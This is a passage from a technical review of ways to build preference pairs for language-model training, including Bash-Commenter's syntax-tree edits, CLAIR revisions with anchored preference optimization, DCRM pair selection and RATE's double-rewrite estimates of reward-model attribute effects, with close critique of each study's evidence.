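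None of these people judged the training pairs. The study doesn't measure how often speakers would have chosen the same continuation as the parser, or compare its results with those of a model trained on human labels. Its conclusion that parsers can "stand in for human judgements" is therefore based on gains achieved without human labels. Greynir rejects 11.7% of sentences in a sample of correct modern Icelandic, mostly verbless fragments from parliamentary texts, but that figure is for single sentences. Fakharzadehjahromy and colleagues argue that the parser only has to rank the two continuations correctly more often than not, but its accuracy on the pairs they kept is unknown.

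## Pairs made by editing a syntax tree: Bash commands

A program can also build pairs by editing code. *Bash-Commenter* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this to train a model that explains Bash, the language in which many Linux users type commands and write scripts. Given a command, the model writes a comment, a short English description of what the command does. A wrong comment could lead someone to misunderstand a deletion command and lose files.

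Yu and colleagues continue training Meta's eight-billion-parameter LLaMA 3.1 model, first on 676,524 Bash scripts and some general text, then on 16,623 pieces of code with comments, and finally on 2,034 preference pairs. The last stage uses the ordinary DPO loss. They call it syntax-aware preference optimization because a program makes the pairs by editing a syntax tree.

### From a command to a preference pair

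The command `grep "a"` prints every line of a text that contains the letter a. The option `-v` reverses the selection, so `grep -v "a"` prints the lines without an a. If the text consists of the lines "cat", "dog" and "bird", `grep "a"` prints "cat" and `grep -v "a"` prints "dog" and "bird". The program turns this difference into a preference pair as follows:

1. A parser converts the original command, C, into an abstract syntax tree, which lists the parts of the command and how they fit together. For `grep -v "a"`, the parts are the command name `grep`, the option `-v` and the argument `"a"`.
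2. The program changes one node of the tree. Here it deletes `-v` and writes the tree out again as a new command, C′, which is `grep "a"`.
3. DeepSeek-V3, a large language model, describes the two commands separately. It might write "Prints the lines that do not contain the letter a" for C and "Prints the lines that contain the letter a" for C′.
4. The program takes C as the prompt, the description of C as the chosen response and the description of C′ as the rejected one.
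5. Another model, DeepSeek-R1, checks the finished pair, and the program discards it if it fails.

The rejected comment correctly describes `grep "a"` but not the command in the prompt. In an agreement pair, the rejected response is the edited sentence itself. Here the edited command is used only to produce a plausible misreading of the prompt, and it is not included in the training data.

The label is right only if the edit changes what the command does and DeepSeek-V3 describes both commands correctly. If DeepSeek-V3 missed `-v`, it would describe both commands as printing lines that contain an `a`, and the chosen comment would be as wrong as the rejected one. BLiMP's templates don't have this weakness, because they don't rely on a language model to interpret the sentence.

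### Choosing the edits

To find realistic edits, Yu and colleagues analysed 856 Stack Overflow posts about Bash errors. They used posts from January 2020 to November 2022, before ChatGPT appeared, to ensure that people had written the corrections. Six people classified the errors, and their agreement was 0.82 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Five kinds of edit covered 73.4% of the errors.

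| Kind of edit | Share of errors | Published example | Effect of the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting an option | 28.7% | `grep -v "a"` → `grep "a"` | Prints the lines with an a instead of those without |
| Modifying an argument | 22.1% | `echo "$VAR"` → `echo '$VAR'` | Prints the name of a variable instead of its value |
| Replacing a command | 12.6% | `head -n 5` → `tail -n 5` | Prints the last five lines instead of the first five |
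| Removing a redirection | 6.0% | `ls > f.txt 2>&1` → `ls > f.txt` | Error messages no longer go into the file |
| Adjusting a pipeline | 4.0% | `sort` feeding `uniq -c` → `sort` feeding `uniq` | Merges repeated lines without counting them |

These categories are rather loose. Yu and colleagues list changing `head` to `tail` as substituting an option, although it replaces the command, and their pipeline example only deletes an option. They describe the five kinds as the most representative of a wider range and don't report how many training pairs came from each.

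The posts show which mistakes people make when they write commands, whereas the model has to explain commands. Mistakes in the two tasks are probably related, since someone who forgets what `-v` does can make a mistake when writing or explaining a command that uses it. Yu and colleagues also examined their own model's mistakes before the preference stage. In one comment on a command that finds duplicate files, the model failed to explain that `-i` makes `uniq` ignore capitalisation.

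### Edits that change too little or too much

Changing one node does not guarantee a usable contrast. The type of quotation mark matters in `echo "$VAR"` because Bash replaces a variable with its value inside double quotes but not inside single ones. But `echo "hello"` and `echo 'hello'` print the same thing, so accurate comments on the two commands would be equally good answers to the prompt. The pair about grazing sheep had the same fault, since both sentences were correct.

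Other edits change more than one thing, because every Bash command has its own rules for how options and arguments combine. Deleting `-n` from `head -n 5` leaves `head 5`, which prints the first ten lines of a file called "5". Both the number of lines and the source of the text would then have to change in the comment. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2022), a different team, considered Bash options too irregular to represent well in a syntax tree, and their earlier system, *BashExplainer*, compared commands by other means.

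Deleting an option can also make the rejected comment incomplete instead of false. For `sort -r names.txt`, which sorts in reverse order, the description of the edited command might be "Sorts the lines of names.txt". That is true of the original command but omits the reverse order, so the preference label is still correct. Such a pair teaches the model to mention options, whereas the `grep` pair teaches it what an option means.

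Yu and colleagues discard commands that the parser cannot read, but they don't describe a test of whether the edited command runs or behaves differently from the original. A program could run both commands on sample files in an isolated environment and drop the pair if the results are identical. *BashCoder-R1* (2026), which trains a model to write scripts, uses automatic checks as its training reward. One of them, `bash -n`, looks for syntax errors without running the script. A syntax check alone would not be enough here, because `head 5` is valid Bash.

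### What the judge's 96% measures

DeepSeek-R1 is the only filter for faulty pairs. Yu and colleagues reviewed a random sample of 200 of its decisions by hand, and it agreed with human experts on 192 (96%).

The agreement rate includes pairs that the judge discarded, so it can differ from the share of valid pairs in the training data. Suppose the judge kept 150 of the 200 pairs, and all eight disagreements were over bad pairs that it kept. Then 142 of the 150 kept pairs, or 94.7%, would be valid. If it had kept only 40 pairs, the same eight mistakes would leave 32 valid ones, or 80%. If all eight disagreements were instead over good pairs that it discarded, every kept pair would be valid. Yu and colleagues don't report how many pairs the judge discarded, or how many of the disagreements were over pairs it kept.

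The judge also checked for something narrower than validity, which Yu and colleagues describe as "accuracy and integrity". A judge can correctly confirm that one comment fits the command and the other doesn't, even if the comments also differ in length, tone and detail. The students who reviewed RuBLiMP had to say whether each pair isolated its contrast, but nobody checked these comments for that.

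### Results with and without the preference stage

Yu and colleagues tested the model on 1,064 single-line commands and 1,046 longer scripts. They compared its comments with reference comments using three scores, each from 0 to 100. BLEU-4 counts shared sequences of one to four words, METEOR also counts synonyms and different forms of a word as matches, and ROUGE-L is based on the longest series of words that appears in both comments in the same order. They also retrained the model without some of its stages.

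| Version | Single-line BLEU-4 | METEOR | ROUGE-L | Multi-line BLEU-4 | METEOR | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All stages | 33.40 | 58.26 | 57.03 | 22.15 | 43.89 | 32.80 |
| No preference stage | 23.04 | 50.43 | 46.93 | 20.74 | 40.00 | 32.67 |
| No extra training on scripts | 19.24 | 50.19 | 45.63 | 19.19 | 39.50 | 29.64 |
| Neither | 16.39 | 45.46 | 41.00 | 19.05 | 40.42 | 29.80 |

Removing the preference stage lowered BLEU-4 by 10.36 points on single-line commands but only 1.41 on multi-line scripts. The smaller drop may not be meaningful. Roy and colleagues studied how well such scores predict human ratings of code summaries. *Out of the BLEU* (2022) reports that they found no statistically significant difference between models less than 1.5 points apart, and *Evaluating Code Summarization Techniques* (2023) cites their finding that gains of less than two points don't indicate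 a meaningful difference in quality. However, the multi-line METEOR score fell by 3.89 points, so the preference stage may have had some effect on scripts.

The preference stage also helped a model much less if it had skipped the extra training on scripts. It added 2.85 BLEU-4 points on single-line commands and 0.14 on scripts, where METEOR fell slightly.

The METEOR scores are safer to compare within this table than with those of other systems. Even the version with neither stage scores 45.46, against 30.26 for Bash2Com, an older system, although its BLEU-4 is only half of Bash2Com's. The figures for ten older systems exactly match those in *BashExplainer*, so the METEOR scores may come from two different implementations.

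Twenty-four experienced Bash users also rated comments from 1 to 4, without knowing which system had written them. The table shows the percentage of comments that scored 3 or 4. HBCom is the older system with the best ratings on single-line commands, and GPT-4.1 is an OpenAI model from 2025.

| | Correct | Complete | Natural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-line, Bash-Commenter | 79.5 | 82.0 | 89.0 |
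| Single-line, HBCom | 66.5 | 64.5 | 72.0 |
| Multi-line, Bash-Commenter | 73.0 | 71.0 | 76.0 |
| Multi-line, GPT-4.1 | 69.0 | 69.0 | 72.0 |

The lead over HBCom on 200 single-line commands is too large to be luck, but the lead over GPT-4.1 was measured on only 100 scripts and could easily be due to chance. The raters never saw comments from the version without the preference stage, so their ratings support the finished system but don't measure how much the edited commands contributed to it.

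Yu and colleagues also classified 100 incorrect comments, half of them on single-line commands. They describe these as comments that raters had given a 1 or 2 for correctness, but the published ratings contain only 68 such comments. For single-line commands, the most common error was omitting an option or a parameter (38%), which the pairs made by deleting options were meant to prevent. The preference stage may still have made omissions rarer, but there is no matching count from before it to compare.

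### Two comments by different writers

Ideally, the two comments in the `grep` pair differ only in the words "do not". Yu and colleagues' definition of a minimal pair requires the comments to be similar in wording, so that only the edit separates them, but no step in the process enforces this. DeepSeek-V3 describes each command separately and can use different words, order or level of detail. As a result, the comments, which are the responses DPO compares, may not form a minimal pair even though the commands do.

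Yu and colleagues give conflicting accounts of where the comments came from. They write that they had one model produce both comments in each pair to keep the style consistent, but also that the chosen comments for the 748 single-line pairs are human annotations from the BashExplainer dataset, with errors corrected. If the second account is right, people wrote all the chosen comments for the single-line pairs and DeepSeek-V3 wrote all the rejected ones.

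The BashExplainer comments are short, averaging about 12 words. In an invented pair, the chosen comment might be "Print lines without 'a'" and the rejected one "This command searches the input for lines that contain the letter 'a' and prints them to the terminal". A model can pick the chosen comment without knowing what `-v` means, by favoring short comments that begin with a verb. The dialogue pairs that Padovani and colleagues made with Llama's replies had the same problem.

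The single-line test commands also come from the BashExplainer dataset, so learning its style would raise the test score even if the model understood Bash no better. BLEU-4 is especially sensitive to wording. If the reference is "Print all lines that do not contain the letter a", the false comment "Print all lines that contain the letter a" scores about 54 on its own. The true comment "Show every line without an a" scores 0 because it shares no two consecutive words with the reference. *Enhancing Code Intelligence Tasks with ChatGPT* (2023) makes the general point that such scores measure similarity to human comments, not quality.

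The results on single-line commands fit this explanation. GPT-4.1 scored only 2.67 on BLEU-4, while NNGen, a simple method that finds a similar command and copies its human-written comment, scored 27.85. Without the preference stage, Bash-Commenter also scored below NNGen, at 23.04. It had just been trained on a mixture of short human comments and much longer ones drafted by language models, so moving back towards the human style may have improved its score a good deal. On multi-line scripts, where a language model generated both comments in each pair, the preference stage raised BLEU-4 by only 1.41 points.

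Style may therefore account for part of the 10.36 points. This is an inference from how Yu and colleagues built the data, and they did not test it. Without the extra training on scripts, the preference stage added only 2.85 points, which counts against style as the whole explanation, since a model shouldn't need to know much Bash to learn to write short comments.

The multi-line gain could be small for reasons other than style, so the gap between 10.36 and 1.41 doesn't estimate the style effect either. Comments in the combined dataset average 123 tokens, which implies an average of about 230 for the multi-line ones. Changing one option in a script may affect only a few words of the comment, while DPO spreads its updates over all of it. Even if the model understood that option better, a score based on word overlap would barely change.

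### Comparison with ordinary preference pairs

Yu and colleagues' results don't show whether editing the commands works better than other ways of making pairs, because they did not train a version on 2,034 ordinary preference pairs. The closest comparison is *SQL-Commenter* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a project by largely the same team on explaining database queries. It uses the same base model and three stages, but its preference pairs involve no syntax trees. A language model drafted the chosen comments, and experts corrected them. To make the rejected ones, the team gave DeepSeek-V3.1 the query and the good comment and told it to write a poor explanation with one of eight flaws, such as vagueness or technical errors.

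*SQL-Commenter* used 3,016 of these pairs in its preference stage. Removing that stage lowered BLEU-4 by 9.18 to 11.33 points on three test sets, about as much as on single-line Bash commands. The comparison is not controlled, since the task and the data differ and *SQL-Commenter* trained on its pairs three times instead of once. Still, a gain of this size evidently doesn't require minimal edits.

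A controlled experiment could keep the prompts and chosen comments the same and change only the rejected comments. One version would use the existing descriptions of the edited commands, and another would use DeepSeek-V3's accurate descriptions of the original commands. In the second version, the chosen and rejected single-line comments would differ only in style. If training on that version produced a similar gain, the edits would have contributed little. DeepSeek-V3 could also write each rejected comment by changing only what the edit requires in the chosen one, which would keep their wording similar.

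The program could also get more use out of the existing comments by using each pair in both directions. For the prompt `grep -v "a"`, the chosen comment is that the command prints lines without an a. For the prompt `grep "a"`, the chosen and rejected comments would be switched. Each comment would then be chosen once and rejected once, so a preference for one writer's style would help on one prompt and hurt equally on the other. BLiMP's paradigms with "who" and "that" offset each other in a similar way. To get both prompts right, the model's preference would have to depend on whether the command contains `-v`.

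## Pairs made by a language model's revisions: CLAIR

A language model can also make one side of a pair by editing the other. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) does this with whole chat answers, in a method called Contrastive Learning from AI Revisions (CLAIR). The model being trained writes an answer, and a stronger model improves it while changing as little as it can. The resulting pairs are used as training data, and their two sides differ much more than those of a grammar pair like "bark" and "barks".

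### From an answer to its revision

1. A program takes a prompt from UltraFeedback, a widely used collection of prompts with answers from several models.
2. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the Meta model in training, answers the prompt. Its answer becomes the rejected response.
3. GPT-4-turbo, a stronger OpenAI model, receives the prompt and the answer. Its instructions cast it as a teacher who must "minimally improve a student's answer", making it clearer, more correct and more engaging, and copying every part that needs no correction. It first writes down its reasoning and then the revised answer, which becomes the chosen response.
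4. The program discards the pair if GPT-4-turbo ignored the required format or changed the length too much. Large changes in length mostly occurred when it had misunderstood the instructions.

About 32,000 prompts yielded 29,000 pairs.

In the published example, a user supplies a table of five restaurants, three of them in Paris, and asks how relevant "A restaurant in Paris" is to it. Llama's answer gives the number of Parisian restaurants as two in one place and three in another. The revision changes the incorrect "two" to "three" and keeps the outline and the verdict ("Highly Relevant"). It also adds a remark about Paris as a culinary capital, drops Llama's closing question, and is about a fifth longer. Only the corrected count is clearly an improvement, and a true minimal pair would have changed nothing else.

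The intended contrast is broad, since a revision may be clearer, more correct or more engaging. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues don't report having people check whether the revisions were better.

### The case for revising

Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia. One answer is "Great question! The capital of Australia is Sydney." and the other is "Canberra." A preference for "Canberra." doesn't show whether the judge liked the correct city, the brevity or the missing compliment, and DPO will reinforce all three. If the better answer is instead "Great question! The capital of Australia is Canberra.", only the city can explain the preference. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues describe this as a credit assignment problem, which gets easier as the two answers differ in fewer ways.

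The model can still learn a writer's style instead of the improvement, as it may have done with the Bash comments, because GPT-4-turbo edited every chosen response and none of the rejected ones. Light revision should make this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

### Four datasets and two measures of closeness

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues compared CLAIR with three other datasets built from the same prompts.

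| Dataset | Rejected response | Chosen response | Word overlap (%) | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIR | Llama's answer | GPT-4-turbo's revision of it | 43.11 | 1108 |
| On-policy judge | The worse of two Llama answers, according to GPT-4-turbo | The better one | 39.06 | 1258 |
| Off-policy judge | The worse of two answers by other models, already judged in UltraFeedback | The better one | 18.05 | 1203 |
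| Stronger Preferred | Llama's answer | GPT-4-turbo's own answer, written from scratch | 24.35 | 1607 |

Word overlap is the Jaccard similarity, the number of distinct tokens that occur in both texts divided by the number that occur in at least one. Edit distance is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other. If each word is one token, "The dogs bark" and "The dogs barks" have an overlap of 2/4, or 50%, and an edit distance of 1.

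CLAIR's contrasts are much better than Stronger Preferred's but only slightly better than the on-policy judge's, although D'Oosterlinck and colleagues write that CLAIR's are the best "by a wide margin". If both answers use equally many distinct tokens, they share about 60% of them at an overlap of 43% and about 56% at an overlap of 39%. By this measure, GPT-4-turbo's "minimal" revisions were barely closer to the originals than Llama's second attempts were to its first. An edit distance of 1,108 is enough to replace nearly 200 English words. The off-policy edit distance makes those pairs look closer than they are, because the answers are shorter and leave less to edit.

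Neither measure shows that a revision changed only the quality. "The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog" have an overlap of 100% but opposite meanings. In the restaurant example, correcting the digit changes one character, while the remark about the culinary capital takes dozens of characters and adds almost nothing. In *DCRM*, Huang and Goyal (2025) make the general objection that edit distance doesn't distinguish between noise and the differences a model should learn. A small distance limits how much else can have changed, but finding changes unrelated to quality takes a different kind of test.

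### Anchored preference optimization

The same paper introduces a family of losses, anchored preference optimization (APO), to address another gap in preference data. A label shows which of two responses is better, but not whether that response is better than what the model already writes. If a model's answers usually deserve 9 out of 10 and it is trained on pairs that prefer an 8 to a 6, making the 8 more likely would make the model worse. This is a risk with UltraFeedback, where models ranked below Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote about 80% of the chosen answers.

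Let $r_w = \beta\,\Delta(y_w)$ and $r_l = \beta\,\Delta(y_l)$ be the scaled changes in log-probability from the DPO loss. The two main variants are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{zero}} = -\sigma(r_w) + \sigma(r_l), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{down}} = \sigma(r_w) - \sigma(r_w - r_l).$$

APO-zero rewards the model for making the chosen response more likely than it was at the start of training and the rejected one less likely. It suits data whose chosen responses are better than the model's own, as CLAIR's should be. *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (2026) gives much the same condition for using APO-zero with speech models. APO-down lowers the probability of both responses, but lowers the rejected one's more. It suits data whose chosen responses are worse than the model's own.

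At the start of training, APO-zero pushes the chosen response up and the rejected one down equally hard, as DPO does. The two methods differ later because the strength of each APO-zero push is $\sigma(r)(1-\sigma(r))$, which depends on that response's own change and shrinks as $r$ moves away from zero. Suppose training with $\beta = 0.1$ has lowered the log-probability of the chosen response by 10 and that of the rejected one by 50, so $r_w = -1$ and $r_l = -5$. DPO's strength depends on the margin between them, which is 4, so it pushes both responses with a strength of only $\sigma(-4) \approx 0.018$. APO-zero pushes the chosen response up with a strength of 0.197 and the rejected one down with 0.007, so its update goes almost entirely toward raising the chosen response. This gives it some protection against likelihood displacement.

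### What training on the revisions achieved

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on each dataset with each loss for 18 passes through the data, saving the model after each pass. They tested the saved models on the June and August 2024 versions of MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers. Before this training, the model scored 41.45% and 40.5%. The table shows the gain of the best of the 18 saved models in percentage points, with the June version first. The last column shows results for ordinary fine-tuning on only the chosen responses.

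| Dataset | DPO | APO-zero | APO-down | Chosen only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIR | 0.55 / 5.05 | 7.65 / 5.95 | −1.05 / −1.20 | 0.95 / 2.70 |
| On-policy judge | 4.00 / 5.20 | 4.65 / 5.35 | 3.65 / 4.25 | 0.65 / 4.20 |
| Off-policy judge | 1.10 / 4.30 | 0.80 / 4.65 | 2.70 / 4.80 | −1.95 / 2.85 |
| Stronger Preferred | −5.00 / −3.10 | −1.70 / −4.85 | −6.50 / 1.65 | 2.45 / 5.05 |

CLAIR with APO-zero did best on both versions, and its gain of 7.65 points closed 45% of the gap to GPT-4-turbo. That figure is probably too high, because it comes from the best of 18 models, chosen by their scores on the test itself. The average gain across all 18 was 2.93 points, still the highest average in the study for that version. Each score also has a standard error of about 1.6 points from the choice of the 988 questions alone. Just over half of the net gain came from trivia questions, where accuracy rose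 from 34.3% to 49.2%. Accuracy on MMLU exam questions fell from 43.7% to 39.0%.

With plain DPO, the revisions did worse on the June version of MixEval-Hard than on-policy pairs, in which GPT-4-turbo chose between two Llama answers. On the August version, the two methods did about equally well. The on-policy pairs also did better on AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a language model compares each answer with a baseline model's and the score is corrected for answer length. Their best gain there was 7.63 points, compared with 5.08 for CLAIR. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues trust MixEval-Hard more because its questions have known answers.

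It is unclear how much APO contributed. For CLAIR, replacing DPO with APO-zero added 7.1 points on the June questions but only 0.9 on the August ones. The variants mostly performed as predicted, with APO-down best for the off-policy pairs and harmful for CLAIR. The exception was Stronger Preferred, where APO-zero made the model worse. It should have worked well there, because GPT-4-turbo's own answers were presumably better than Llama's.

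Stronger Preferred is also the most useful comparison for judging minimal contrast, because in both it and CLAIR, Llama wrote the rejected responses and GPT-4-turbo wrote the chosen ones. With DPO, CLAIR scored 5.55 and 8.15 points higher. Poor chosen responses probably don't explain Stronger Preferred's lower scores, since fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone worked better with GPT-4-turbo's own answers than with its revisions. The lower scores seem to come from contrasting those answers with Llama's, which fits the claim that DPO trains the model on any difference between chosen and rejected responses. But the revisions are also closer to what Llama would write itself, and the experiment can't separate the benefit of that from the benefit of fewer irrelevant differences.

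### How large the contrast should be

Researchers who recommend large contrasts usually mean a large difference in quality, as scored by a reward model. CLAIR is designed to produce pairs with a small difference in wording. A pair can have both, because correcting one digit can turn a wrong answer into a right one.

*Finding the Sweet Spot* varies only the difference in quality between the two responses. The researchers sampled 200 answers per prompt from one model and picked seven that ranged from the lowest reward to the highest. They trained a separate model on each of the 21 possible pairings, and repeated this for each of four starting models. The figures below are for Llama-3-8B-Instruct with the chosen response two standard deviations above the mean reward.

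| Reward of the rejected response | AlpacaEval win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| One standard deviation above the mean | 34.63 |
| At the mean | 47.81 |
| One below | 47.73 |
| Two below | 48.18 |
| The lowest of all 200 | 42.63 |

Pairs with a very small reward gap work badly, and so do pairs that use the worst available answer as the rejected one, but between those extremes the size of the gap hardly matters. The pairs with small gaps were also far from minimal. Their answers were generated independently, so even with nearly equal rewards they differed in wording, order and detail, and almost none of those differences were related to quality.

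Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, also find that the gap matters little beyond some minimum. When they kept the chosen responses identical and widened the gap by swapping the rejected ones, the AlpacaEval win rate rose by only 0.8 to 1.4 points. Better chosen responses with roughly the same gap added 7.1 to 8.7 points. They also derive the model that DPO would reach with unlimited data and flexibility:

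$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x),$$

where $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ are the distributions of chosen and rejected responses. If they are the same, the model learns nothing. With $\beta = 0.1$, a response that is twice as common among the chosen as among the rejected gets a boost of $2^{10}$, or about a thousand, whether it is common there because it is correct or because GPT-4-turbo likes its phrasing. The derivation assumes that the two responses are independent of each other, which a revision and its original are not, so it can only be a rough guide to CLAIR.

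Other researchers skip both revision and judging, and always prefer the stronger model's answer. In *Automatic Pair Construction for Contrastive Post-training*, Xu, Rosset and colleagues (2024) paired answers from InstructGPT, ChatGPT and GPT-4. They report that DPO brought a large improvement even after further fine-tuning had stopped helping, and that training on easier pairs first and harder ones later helped more. Stronger Preferred failed, by contrast, possibly because the model trained on it, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, had already been through extensive post-training.

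Huang and Goyal side with the sceptics. They paired answers from Gemma-2-9B with answers from the weaker Mistral-7B and always marked Gemma's as chosen. Training on these pairs lowered the AlpacaEval score of LLaMA-3.2-1B from 14.15 to 10.31. When a reward model labelled each of the same pairs individually, the score rose to 20.01. The model trained on the fixed labels picked up Gemma's stylistic habits, such as using more emojis.

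### Smaller differences from the same source

Huang and Goyal also come closest to testing whether smaller differences help when the source of the responses stays the same. They had five answers per prompt from one model. The usual method pairs the answer with the highest reward with the one with the lowest. They instead chose the pair with the largest value of

$$\text{DCRM} = \frac{\sigma(r_\Delta) - 0.5}{e_\Delta + p_\Delta + 1},$$

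where $r_\Delta$ is the difference in reward, $e_\Delta$ is the edit distance in tokens, and $p_\Delta$ is the difference between the two log-probabilities under the reference model. A high value means a lot of quality difference per unit of other difference. The table shows averages before and after this change, with rewards in hundredths.

| Model in training | Source of the answers | Edit distance | Reward difference | AlpacaEval |
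|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | itself | 427 → 370 | 2.82 → 2.52 | 22.36 → 22.41 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | Mistral-7B | 526 → 410 | 2.13 → 1.79 | 15.49 → 17.42 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | itself | 434 → 356 | 4.22 → 3.58 | 22.80 → 24.77 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | Mistral-7B | 526 → 339 | 2.13 → 1.78 | 19.43 → 21.73 |

These gains can't come from improving the chosen responses, because the usual method already takes the answer with the highest reward, and the new method can only match it or choose one with a lower reward. Three of the four gains are about two points, which is not much on a test of 805 questions, but no score fell. Part of the benefit might come from not always using the worst answer as the rejected response, which also helped in *Finding the Sweet Spot*.

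When Huang and Goyal ignored the reward difference and chose the closest pairs for LLaMA-2-7B, its AlpacaEval score fell from 22.41 to 14.81, not far above the 12.57 it had before training. Leaving out only the edit distance raised the score from 22.41 to 24.04 but lowered the scores on two other benchmarks, so it isn't clear that similar wording helped. Even the closest sets in the table average over 300 token edits per pair, so these results are evidence about somewhat smaller differences between independent answers, and only indirectly about minimal pairs.

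The *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a different use of revision, in a preference dataset of about 700,000 conversations for a family of small models. A jury of language models picks the best and worst of several answers, and for prompts that test instruction-following, CLAIR then improves the best one. As described, the rejected response is still the worst answer, not the unrevised version of the best one. The revision therefore improves the chosen response, as Pan and colleagues would recommend, but the two responses do not form a minimal pair.

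D'Oosterlinck and colleagues say the best amount of revision is unknown, and suggest building versions of CLAIR with increasingly heavy revisions. Heavier revisions would probably also produce better answers, so the similarity between the paired texts and the gap in their quality would change together. One could avoid this by building two datasets with the same revised answers as the chosen responses, pairing each with the original in one dataset and with another Llama answer that has the same reward as the original in the other. The datasets would then have the same chosen responses, sources and quality gap, and would differ only in how closely the paired texts match.

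## Checking that a rewrite changed only what was intended: RATE

Edit distance measures how much a rewrite changed, but not whether the unintended changes matter. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to check this by measuring how strongly a reward model's score depends on one attribute of a response, such as sentiment or length. The rewrites come from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the method allows for imperfections in them. Reber and colleagues used RATE to examine reward models and did not train any models on the rewrites, but the same calculation can test pairs made for training.

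### Two causes in one score

Suppose a language model is asked to make the film review "teh acting was awful and i fell asleep twice" positive and change nothing else. It returns "The acting was wonderful, and I was captivated." The rewrite changes the sentiment as intended, but it also changes the spelling, capitalization and length. If a reward model scores the rewrite higher, it may be rewarding the praise, the correct spelling, or both.

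The method that Reber and colleagues call naive compares existing positive and negative reviews. It doesn't use a rewriter but has a similar problem, because the positive reviews may also be longer or better written.

### Rewriting twice

RATE compares two rewrites with each other:

1. Take a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ and note whether it has the attribute ($W=1$) or not ($W=0$).
2. Have the language model rewrite it to the opposite value, changing nothing else.
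3. Have the model rewrite the result back to the original value.
4. Score both rewrites and subtract the score of the one without the attribute from the score of the one with it. The original's score plays no part.
5. Average the differences over the dataset.

If $R$ is the reward model's score and $\text{Re}(y,w)$ is a rewrite of $y$ to the value $w$, the estimate for one response is

$$\hat\tau = \begin{cases} R(x,\text{Re}(y,1)) - R(x,\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y,1),0)) & \text{if } W=0,\\ R(x,\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y,0),1)) - R(x,\text{Re}(y,0)) & \text{if } W=1. \end{cases}$$

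For example, suppose the attribute is worth 0.5 points and any rewritten text scores 0.3 points higher because its grammar is cleaner.

| | Original lacks the attribute | Original has the attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| First rewrite | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| Rewritten back | 2.3 | 2.8 |
| Estimate from original and first rewrite | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Estimate from the two rewrites | 0.5 | 0.5 |

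A single rewrite gives an estimate of 0.8 in one direction and 0.2 in the other, because the grammar bonus is added to only one side of the comparison. With two rewrites, the bonus is added to both sides and cancels.

In one published example that comes close to this, the attribute was whether a review begins with a vowel, which should hardly matter. The original began "Imagine that you aer asked by yoru date", with typos that were apparently planted. GPT-4o changed the opening to "Picture being asked by your date" and then back to "Imagine being asked by your date". ArmoRM, an open reward model, scored the three versions 0.064, 0.096 and 0.095. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that beginning with a vowel lowers the score by 0.032 points, while comparing the two rewrites suggests a drop of only 0.001.

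### When the error cancels

Reber and colleagues prove that the average is correct in expectation under two assumptions. One is that the score is a sum of two separate parts:

$$R = R_{W,Z}(x,W,Z) + R_\xi(x,\xi).$$

Here $Z$ stands for features that rewriting doesn't change, such as the topic, and $\xi$ for features that it may change by accident, such as grammar. The other assumption is that $\xi$ has the same distribution in every rewrite, whichever way the rewrite flips the attribute and whether it starts from a person's text or an earlier rewrite. The expected value of $R_\xi$ is then the same for both rewrites and cancels in the difference.

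Now suppose the rewriter adds 0.3 to the score when it makes a review positive but only 0.1 when it makes one negative, perhaps because its negative versions contain odd phrases. A text that starts at 2.0 gets 2.8 after the first rewrite and 2.1 after the second, so the estimate is 0.7 instead of 0.5. In general, the estimate is the true effect plus the difference between the two errors, and more data won't remove that difference.

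Something similar happened with neutral questions, which have no clear sentiment to flip. In a question about folding clothes, GPT-4o changed "always the same size" to "annoyingly the same size". Reber and colleagues looked for such cases by hand and used only datasets in which the attribute made sense throughout.

Errors can also accumulate. If the second rewrite adds another 0.3, the same text gets 2.8 and then 2.6, and the estimate falls to 0.2.

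Sometimes the first rewrite destroys content that the second can't restore. When GPT-4o was told to make a summary of treatments for anxiety less helpful, it reduced it to "There are pills and talking." When told to make that more helpful, it asked for more details about the pills. ArmoRM scored the original 0.164, the first rewrite 0.047 and the second 0.040. Comparing the two rewrites therefore suggests that helpfulness slightly lowers the score. Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives a difference of 0.117 in favor of helpfulness, which is surely closer to the truth in this case. GPT-4o never saw the prompts, which Reber and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation for attributes like helpfulness.

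A rewrite may also fail to change the intended attribute. In the vowel test, GPT-4o once changed "Up until the last 20 minutes" to "Until the last 20 minutes", which still begins with a vowel. Subtracting the two scores can't reveal this, because a difference near zero could mean that the attribute doesn't affect the score or that it never changed. A separate check has to confirm that the attribute changed before the scores are compared.

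### Tests on known and unknown effects

Reber and colleagues tested RATE on a case where the correct answer was nearly known. They used DistilBERT, a small sentiment classifier, as if it were a reward model, because length should barely affect whether it classifies a film review as positive. They drew samples of about 9,000 reviews in which length and sentiment were increasingly correlated, until every positive review was long and every negative one short. The naive method gave a large estimate of length's effect, while RATE's estimate stayed close to zero.

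RATE repeated this test on 5,148 answers from HelpSteer, a dataset with human ratings, to measure how much ArmoRM rewards helpfulness. As helpfulness became more correlated with complexity in the sample, the naive estimate rose. The estimates from one and two rewrites both stayed nearly constant, with two rewrites slightly steadier. This is good evidence against the naive method but weaker evidence for the second rewrite, because the true effect is unknown and a method with a constant error would look just as steady.

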